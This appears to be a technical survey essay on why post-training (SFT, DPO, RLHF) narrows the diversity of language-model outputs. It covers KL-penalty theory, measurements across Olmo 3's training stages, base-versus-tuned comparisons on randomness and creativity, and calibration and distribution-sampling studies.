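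More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would retain it, because raters actually have the preference. It also disputes that collapse is guaranteed, because some models are more varied than the human data they are compared with.

### Is the penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term itself. The divergence consists of two parts:

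$$-\beta D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln \rho_i$$

The first part is a bonus for entropy, the measure of spread from the doctor example. The second keeps the model close to answers that are likely under the reference model. Because β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the reference model also reduces the entropy bonus. The proposed remedy is to give each part its own weight.

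Collapse is worse without the KL term, so it seems odd to blame the term for it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that without any penalty, the model gives the majority's preferred answer every time, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. A stronger KL term would also amplify majorities less, as the table shows. The complaint of Slocum and colleagues is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that part of the penalty promotes variety but has far too little weight.

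Xiao and colleagues criticise the same term for a different reason. They want the trained model's shares to match the raters' preferences, and they show that the reference model prevents this even at β = 1. Suppose 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of raters favour A, B, C and D, and the reference model has the same shares. The optimum multiplies the two sets of shares together and rescales them to total 100 per cent. This in effect counts the same majority twice, and the shares become 81, 11, 6 and 3 per cent.

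If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0 or 1, the raters have no influence, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They looked for it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating two answers to each request and comparing their probabilities. The reference models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward models had much weaker preferences.

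Xiao and colleagues suspect that text length explains this result. A text's probability shrinks with every token, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one of the same kind. The difference in probability between two texts is therefore weak evidence of how often the model writes about each group. Two stories about doctors of different nationalities may differ in probability by a factor of a billion even if the reference model writes about both nationalities equally often.

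A different penalty might narrow the spread less. The usual one, reverse KL, has a reputation for settling on a single peak of the target distribution, while forward KL, which swaps the two distributions inside the divergence, has a reputation for covering all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reputation comes from fitting simple curves to complicated data. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either version. The outcome depends on whether the target has several peaks, and the penalty helps to set the target.

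With a forward penalty the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt but

$$\pi_i = \frac{\beta \rho_i}{\Lambda - r_i}$$

where the constant Λ makes the shares add up. In the example where A stories score 0.81 and the rest 0.80, A's share comes out as follows.

| β | Reverse KL (usual) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| 0.01 | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.996% | 95.7% |

At the lowest β, forward KL leaves rare members about one answer in 23, compared with one in 27,000 under reverse KL. But a model that answers A 95.7 per cent of the time has still collapsed for practical purposes. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that any penalty based on an f-divergence, a family that includes both versions of KL, carries over the biases of the reference model it uses.

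GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself leads to collapse, whichever algorithm is used. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that was equally probable under the reference model. But their standard for diversity is demanding, since it requires all high-reward answers to have high probability. A model that kept D at 1 per cent because D made up 1 per cent of the training text would fail that standard, even though it might be perfectly calibrated to a reference distribution. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" therefore covers two complaints, that training can make the reference model's shares more skewed and that it can leave them as skewed as they were.

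### What happens when the rewards tie?

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and

$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}$$

at every β, under either direction of KL. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer that began 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one was still 15 times as likely after training. With exact ties between A, B, C and D, the optimum therefore stays at 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. To sharpen these shares, there has to be a reward gap somewhere, or training has to end up somewhere other than the optimum.

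Right-or-wrong rewards give every valid answer the same score, so by themselves they don't determine how a model should spread probability among valid answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that adding a KL penalty does. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its invalid answers removed and its valid answers in their original proportions.

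Training can still favour one group when all passing answers get the same reward. A group's share at the optimum is proportional to its reference share times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its texts. With right-or-wrong rewards and a tiny β, that average is in effect proportional to the group's pass rate. Suppose 90 per cent of the model's A stories pass a quality test and 60 per cent of the others do, because the model has read more about A. Filtering then raises A's share from 55 to 65 per cent, although no rater cares about nationality.

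When scores are finely graded and β is small enough, nearly all the probability goes to the few highest-scoring stories, each of which contains a doctor of some nationality. If the highest-scoring story happens to be about Dr Amelia, her name becomes the default, even if raters rewarded the story for something else and gave her name no thought.

The optimum is also only the destination. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the route itself favours whatever is already common. They consider ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward, with one adjustable number per outcome, and find that

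$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. Each advantage has the outcome's own probability in front of it. If A and D are equally good and both better than average, A still gains on D because the model produces A more often and so reinforces it more often. That makes A more common still, and the loop continues.

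The effect can be large. Suppose half of a model's output is unusable and scores 0, while the usable stories all score 1 and are split 55/20/15/10 among groups A, B, C and D. Under this equation, by the time unusable output has fallen to 1 per cent, A makes up 88 per cent of the usable stories and D about 2 per cent. The KL-penalised optimum for the same rewards would keep A at 55 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in a grid where two endpoints earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to the first and only 7 to the second. A model that used all 42 paths equally often would reach the first endpoint 83 per cent of the time. They trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others in the same batch, and added an entropy bonus. The model found both endpoints early in training, but by the end it reached the first nearly 100 per cent of the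 time. A nationality that a language model can express through eleven surnames has a similar advantage over one with a single surname.

The claim that collapse is inevitable goes too far. If every outcome has exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so the loop starts only when some output has a lower reward. Real training nearly always includes such outputs. The loop also depends on how training updates the model. Natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step, cancels the probability that multiplies the advantage, so tied outcomes keep their original ratio.

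The third problem is that Sinha and colleagues describe the KL penalty as merely opposing the collapse, when it also changes the objective and therefore where training settles. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows this for the split between right and wrong answers under noisy rewards. Without a penalty, the split goes to one extreme or the other. With any penalty weight β above zero, it settles in between, where the effects of the reward and the reference model balance. For tied answers, the KL-penalised optimum likewise restores the reference model's ratio. When β is very small, this restoring effect is weak, so a training run of ordinary length may stop long before it has undone the drift.

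### Which explanation fits a missing nationality?

The rival explanations mostly concern different parts of one process. Zhang and colleagues explain where a reward gap in favour of common answers might come from. Slocum and colleagues, and GX-Chen and colleagues, explain what a small β does to any gap, whatever its source. Xiao and colleagues add the reference model's biases, and Sinha and colleagues add drift during training. The researchers disagree mainly when they claim to have found the root cause. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that the raters' bias could cause collapse even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. That is true, but at β = 1 a 52/48 bias would hardly be visible in the output. Of these mechanisms, only the one from Sinha and colleagues can narrow a set of exactly tied answers.

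For an underdetermined category such as a doctor's nationality, the argument depends on the reward gap between stories that differ only in nationality, which none of these papers measures. If the gap is as small as the per-token estimate of 50.1 to 49.9 suggests, detecting it reliably would take nearly 700,000 comparisons of such stories. A reward model trained on far fewer would have errors larger than the gap, and those errors could favour any nationality. Training amplifies these errors just as it amplifies real preferences. The default might then be A because raters like the familiar, or D because of an error in the reward model, and a reader could not tell the cause from the stories alone.

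Anyone with access to a reward model could check this by taking a few thousand stories, changing only the surname in each, and comparing the scores. The average difference divided by β gives a first estimate of how far training would push the nationalities apart.

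## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Preference training is only one of the steps that turn a base model into an assistant, and some models lose most of their variety before it begins.

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared two of the steps. They used SFT to teach LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, and then trained the model further with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured diversity within a prompt, which is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ, and diversity across prompts, which is how much summaries of different posts differ. Diversity across prompts falls if a model writes in much the same way whatever the post is about.

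Within prompts, the RLHF version was far less varied than the SFT version in both wording and meaning. Across prompts, the difference was small. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the SFT version. Across prompts, the selected summaries were at least about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so selection by the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across prompts.

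When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, both performance and the diversity of responses to the same prompt fell. In theory, a larger β should preserve variety, but these runs may not have reached the optimum that the theory describes.

The diversity comparison left out the base model, so it couldn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed. SFT may not have removed much in this case, because Reddit users had written the example summaries.

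Later studies reached different conclusions about which step reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that attributes the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT and another that attributes the loss in stories to DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from measuring different things.

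### Following Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety is lost at each stage of Olmo 3's training. They tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model, Think and Instruct (the version for direct answers) after each of their three post-training stages, and six RL-Zero models, which go from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks, each model gave 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

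The four measures of variety were distinct word sequences, distance in meaning, contradictions between answers, and the Vendi score. To measure distance in meaning, a separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the 16 answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and near 1 if they have nothing in common. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

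| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Both assistants keep a little over a third of the base model's variety, but they lose the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the SFT data. Think learned from the answers of just two similar models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it had only a narrow range of answers to imitate. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. DPO then had little variety left to remove from Think, and more to remove from Instruct.

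The table's comparison of Think and Instruct does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT version instead of the base model. That version had already lost 62 per cent of the variety. After Instruct's SFT, 38 per cent was still missing, so training on the broader examples brought some variety back. Think and Instruct also differ in whether their examples include written reasoning. Nobody has yet changed only the number of teachers, and Karouzos and colleagues call for direct tests of the data.

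SFT, DPO and RLHF can each create a default when the training data is one-sided. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. All three methods made the trained side increasingly dominant when the request named neither side. Under SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions long before finishing their first pass through the training data.

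The averages in the table don't show the separate results for story writing, the task closest to the doctor story. In stories, SFT removed 56 per cent of the variety from Olmo 3 Think and 49 per cent from Olmo 3 Instruct, while DPO removed only 6 and 9 per cent. Instruct lost the most variety to DPO in news summaries, maths, factual questions and predicting what code does. If Olmo 3 is typical, preference training directly causes only a small part of the sameness in stories. It may still contribute indirectly through the teacher models, which had their own post-training.

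The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning isn't to blame, because most of these runs hardly changed what the model could do. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they scored between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 for the base model and 93 for Think. None of the runs had a reward aimed at stories, and a judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, so it isn't surprising that the stories stayed varied.

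One RL-Zero model that trained for longer on code improved a great deal and solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval programming tasks. Its correct solutions were more alike than the base model's, with an average distance between them of 0.07 instead of 0.12. In Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage alone also removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

### Sixteen answers that count as fewer than two

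The Vendi score, which fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 over Olmo 3's post-training, uses the same embeddings as the distance in meaning. Sixteen answers give a 16-by-16 table of similarities, with 1 wherever an answer meets itself. After division by 16, the table has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and these take the place of the group shares in the formula for the effective number:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

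For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the answers are unrelated, $s$ is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If $s$ is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 1.2.

A model can therefore score 1.8 without giving roughly two kinds of answer. If every pair among sixteen answers were 0.12 apart, which is Think's average distance, the score would be 1.9. The score can't distinguish one theme with small variations from two separate themes. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the score and the distance come from the same embeddings, so the fall in the score doesn't independently confirm the fall in distance.

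Variety in wording often rose while variety in meaning fell. In Think's stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This can happen because a model can write new sentences each time about the same Dr Amelia looking after the same father. Some of the rise is probably due to the base model repeating itself, which base models tend to do at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. At its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1, the base model scored 0.36. That is still far below 0.80, so a developer who checked only the wording would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

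Think's written reasoning might also cause the narrowing, if the model arrives at the same plan each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model answered at once. The distance between its stories rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, less than half the base model's 0.54. The distance between its answers to questions about contested topics rose from 0.09 to 0.10. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, and that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore variety on any task.

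Their own figures for summaries contradict the last part. With reasoning off, the distance between Think's summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries also got worse. A judge model chose them over the reference summaries 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. Much of the regained variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

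The chat format may narrow answers too. Software usually wraps a request to an assistant in a template, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* by Yun and colleagues, which reports that these templates themselves reduce diversity. If so, the same weights could give more varied answers to the same request in a different format.

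### How much of the loss was only mistakes?

Losing variety is an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all 16 answers and then between only the correct ones. If training had removed only wrong answers, the correct ones would be as varied as before. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. Its last column shows the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

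| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was faulty code. On IFEval, the model mostly stopped giving answers that would have passed. Karouzos and colleagues report similar results, with errors making up 83 per cent of the lost variety on HumanEval and under 10 per cent on IFEval. For MBPP they give 38 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the distances they publish.

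The models' correct answers also come from somewhat different sets of problems. Measuring distance requires at least two correct answers to the same prompt, and the base model probably meets that requirement more often on easy problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions. The comparison could therefore understate how much variety training removed.

A model that loses correct answers gains less from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by asking the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think already scored 93 per cent and had less room to improve. The comparison is fairer on a set of algebra problems where an RL-Zero model and Think without reasoning both scored about 49 per cent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice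 as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

This method can't separate good narrowing from bad in the doctor stories, because a story has no correct answer. The judge model preferred both assistants' stories to the base model's 97 per cent of the time, which is a large improvement in quality. But it compared only two stories at a time, so, like a human rater, it couldn't judge the mix of groups across the whole set.

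### Can one answer contain what many used to?

Some of the variety may remain within individual answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that an assistant often gathers into one answer what a base model spreads over several. Suppose a base model answers a disputed question five times and says yes three times and no twice. An assistant may give nearly the same answer all five times but explain both sides each time. They call the base model's pattern distributional pluralism, meaning that different answers give different views, and the assistant's pattern Overton pluralism, meaning that each answer gives a range of reasonable views.

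One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions. Word overlap between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, but the chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and whether the chat model's answer covered its content. Base answers with content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, so the chat model seemed to have dropped little of value.

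GPT-4 is a tuned assistant, though, and may undervalue answers that don't look like an assistant's. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also fit the theory less well. Its answers to the disputed questions averaged only 98 words, yet they overlapped more than the Llama chat model's, at 0.45. Short answers have less room to cover alternatives, so thoroughness alone probably doesn't explain the repetition in that model.

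Karouzos and colleagues think both sides are partly right, and that how much each is right depends on the task. Their breakdown of the missing answers supports Lake and colleagues on HumanEval, where most of those answers were wrong, but supports them much less on IFEval.

When a request leaves the group open, a single answer can sometimes include several groups. A reply about the emergency number can list the numbers for several countries, which would be better than picking one at random. But a Portuguese translation has to use one word for "train", and a story with one doctor can't give that doctor every nationality. In those cases the alternatives can appear only in other answers, so the user never sees them if all the answers are alike.

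### Where base models still do better

A base model can beat the assistant built from it on tasks that call for unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Three were successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own assistant.

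Each model was asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's assistant gave it most of the time. The base models also slightly favoured 7, but their answers were far closer to an even spread, with a deviation about a tenth of the tuned models' or less. Here post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, whereas in janus's experiment the tuned model had a new favourite.

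The models also played two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program countered the model's most likely move, and in hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
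| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the model lost 45 points during SFT and another 36 during DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost twice as much during DPO as during SFT. The training data were the same for both games, so which stage causes the largest loss depends on the task as well as the data. Reinforcement learning made little difference in either game, as in Olmo 3's averages.

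West and Potts then had people compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its tuned versions. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but won on overall preference on only one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with only five poems per model on each topic, but its results fit the idea that raters reward the familiar. Training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems and give a model little reason to write original ones.

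Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested how preference training affects models, most of which had already been fine-tuned in other ways. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with only one model in each pair having had preference training. Each model simulated 150 people, and each simulated person named a colour for 199 words on two occasions. A population has real diversity if answers vary more between people than between one person's two attempts. On this measure, human participants scored 15.8 and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about a further 0.5.

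In a second task, the simulated people judged which animals or politicians were most alike, and Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' figures by about 0.08.

These effects are small compared with the gap between the models' diversity and humans', but they don't show how much variety the models lost before preference training. Murthy and colleagues left out the results for the only true base model in the study because it gave so many invalid answers. This also removed the comparison for the only pair of models that used human preferences. The other four pairs used preferences from AI judges.

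### Different assistants with the same habits

Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that different models often share defaults, so people who use different assistants can still get similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, found highly similar outputs among tuned models from many families and of many sizes.

Different models could end up with the same default in at least two ways. Different training recipes can exaggerate the same initial preference, as Meta's and Tulu's both did when they led Llama 3.1 to favour 7. People also pick 7 too often when asked for a random number, so other companies' base models may well have learned the same habit from human text. Defaults may also spread through SFT data. Olmo 3 learned from models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and if one of those favours a particular kind of doctor, Olmo 3 may have learned to favour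 it too.

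## Does the model still know the alternatives it no longer gives?

A model that gives every doctor in its stories the same nationality may still hold information about other nationalities. That information could show up in the probabilities behind its answers, in its description of how common each nationality is, or in a good story about a Nigerian doctor when someone asks for one. These three tests can give different results for the same model.

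### How sure a model is and how often it is right

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort questions into groups by the model's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely answer. They then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of questions the model got right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

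Here $n_b$ of the $N$ questions fall into group $b$, $a_b$ is the share of those the model got right, and $c_b$ is its average confidence on them. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident on 60 questions and right on 48 of them, or 80 per cent. It is 60 per cent confident on another 40 and right on 24, or 60 per cent. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

ECE can detect a collapse that doesn't change accuracy. In the emergency-number question, A is right for 55 per cent of the people asking. A model whose probabilities match the shares is 55 per cent confident in A, so its ECE is 0. The collapsed model is 97 per cent confident in A but right only 55 per cent of the time, so its ECE is 0.42. Both models have the same accuracy because A is the top answer for each.

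But ECE uses only the top answer. A model that puts 55 per cent on A, 45 per cent on B and nothing on C or D also has an ECE of 0, although it never gives two of the four answers.

Tests on facts also give only indirect evidence about the doctor. A model can correctly put all its probability on Paris as the capital of France, but if it becomes just as certain that a fictional doctor is American, it no longer matches any realistic reference distribution of nationalities.

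Early work mostly used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were often well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried to get around this by asking tuned models to state their confidence.

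Longer answers are harder to test because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using school maths, harder maths, trivia and difficult factual questions.

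Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO.

This fits the difference in training objectives. Pre-training and SFT both use log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while DPO doesn't. Log loss fits a model to whatever examples it trains on, so SFT on narrow examples can narrow a model's stories without making it overconfident about trivia. Olmo 3 Think's loss of most of its variety at SFT therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with this result.

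Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models much as Kalai and colleagues do, arguing that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss, so training should correct it. They add that calibration over meanings requires the network to estimate early how its answers will divide. This is because the model has to adjust its first token, before it has written any answer, to make an overconfident answer less likely in all its wordings.

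Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from a maths question alone, how a base model's answers to it would divide. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the model tended to be. Step-by-step reasoning made base models less well calibrated on maths, where it makes the final answer hard to predict in advance. They became underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead. So when a base model answers directly, the spread of its answers seems to be available before it starts. The test covered only base models, so it can't show whether tuned models keep this estimate.

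Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of DPO on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They started from a Mistral 7B model that had gone through SFT. DPO at β = 0.1 made calibration significantly worse on both tests. Versions trained with a larger entropy bonus were better calibrated than the starting model and about as accurate as the DPO version, so overconfidence wasn't necessary for that accuracy.

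An overconfident model may still contain the original shares. If training has only sharpened them, as in the typicality-bias example with γ = 3, sampling at a temperature of 3 restores them exactly. If the shares have become 97, 1, 1 and 1, no temperature can recover the originals, because B and D are now equal and stay equal at every temperature. Slocum and colleagues say that raising the temperature corrects overconfidence well on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that much of the information survives there. In longer text, the same correction quickly produces nonsense.

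### Describing a spread and drawing from it

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which works only if repeated answers vary the way people's answers do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They stated a distribution in the request and asked for one draw from it, repeating this 200 times at a temperature of 1.

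| Distribution in the request | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 98 / 2 / 1 |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

GPT-4o's answer depended on the request. When Jang and colleagues reversed the 70/30 target, its answer switched from A to B. In the third row, it never gave the three options with zero probability, but it also never gave the fifth option, which should have come up half the time. When the target had a single most probable member, GPT-4o gave that member almost every time, like the maximisers in guessing experiments.

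When asked to describe the 70/30 distribution rather than draw from it, GPT-4o did so correctly. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between the shares 55/20/15/10 and the collapsed 97/1/1/1 is 0.42. Across five tasks, the average error ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for single draws, and was 0.03 for two ways of asking for a description.

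That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the request gave the 70/30 split and the model only had to repeat it.

Their survey experiment is a better test of knowledge. It used 100 questions with five-point answers from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and the requests did not include the results. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, with race, sex, age, education, income and party drawn from Pew's data. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. In the other, GPT-4o described the expected split of answers in a single reply, and the error fell to 0.22. Describing the split was more accurate even when the imagined people matched the actual respondents on those six attributes.

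Repeating the same question to the same imagined person 50 times gave the same answer every time in 57 per cent of cases. A real person may also answer consistently, so this is not in itself an error, and the pooled error is stronger evidence. An error of 0.22 is also large, as it puts more than a fifth of the respondents in the wrong place. Pew publishes its results, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them and might describe unpublished opinions less well.

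Describing a distribution is easier for these models than drawing from it because of how developers train them. A good description is the same every time, so a model that always gives its best answer can produce one. Draws have to differ from one reply to the next, but each reply is generated without access to the others. The draws can therefore vary only through the random choice of tokens, and in a collapsed model that choice is barely random.

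Telling the model to follow a random procedure doesn't solve this problem. To draw from a 70/30 split, GPT-4o could pick a random number from 1 to 100 and answer A if the number is 70 or less. But when asked for a random number in that range, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of replies, so it would mostly answer A. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time. With step-by-step instructions for sampling, the average error was still 0.48.

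A higher temperature doesn't help much either. On some targets, the top token's log-probability was more than 14 above the runner-up's, which makes it over a million times as likely. In a 70/30 split the gap is 0.85, so reaching that split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's software allows at most 2, and at that setting the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

A model can also err by favouring an improbable member of the stated distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, gave a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a coin that should land heads once in 200 tosses. The model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent. If it had been picking the more probable side, it would have said tails nearly every time, so it seems to have fallen back on a habit of saying heads. GPT-4o showed the same habit with a fair coin, saying heads 85 per cent of the time.

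For five of six common distribution types, the Qwen model named the type and parameters correctly for at least 90 per cent of the targets. Yet its draws had median errors of 0.37 to 0.82, more than chance would produce. Larger models without special training did no better on new distribution types. Arabi and colleagues attribute the error to the probabilities themselves being wrong, and the best fix without training removed only 19 per cent of it.

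Post-training makes models worse at sampling from a stated distribution, although base models are also poor at it. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five such distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. On a 70/30 split, however, the tuned Llama model was almost perfect and did better than its base model. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

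More training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with continued pre-training, largely on code, sampled slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also took the difference between the weights of the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models and added it to the base in steps. The more they added, the worse the model sampled, and adding 125 per cent of the difference made sampling worse than adding 100 per cent. The change therefore comes with instruction tuning, though these results don't show which of the tuning data caused it.

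### Are the missing answers still within reach?

A model's ranking of possible next tokens can show whether it still has the alternatives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied these rankings in 14 models and call calibration the bottleneck for diversity. They use calibration to mean ranking valid tokens above invalid ones (order calibration) and spreading probability evenly among the valid ones (shape calibration), rather than accuracy about facts or agreement with a population.

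Researchers asked a tuned Llama 3.1 model for a random US state, kept only as many of its top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, and varied the temperature. This could produce answers that were always real states, spread evenly among them. The model had evidently ranked all the valid options above everything else, and its only problem was that it gave most of them little probability. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many tokens to keep. The same procedure failed to produce evenly spread strings of random digits, where the model's ranking was wrong too.

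Stories are harder to test because there is no list of valid continuations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took many possible next words at a point in a text, had the model finish the text from each one, and used a judge model to check whether the result made sense. Usable words appeared far down the model's probability ranking, mixed with unusable ones. So the model could write a sensible story from a word it would almost never produce itself.

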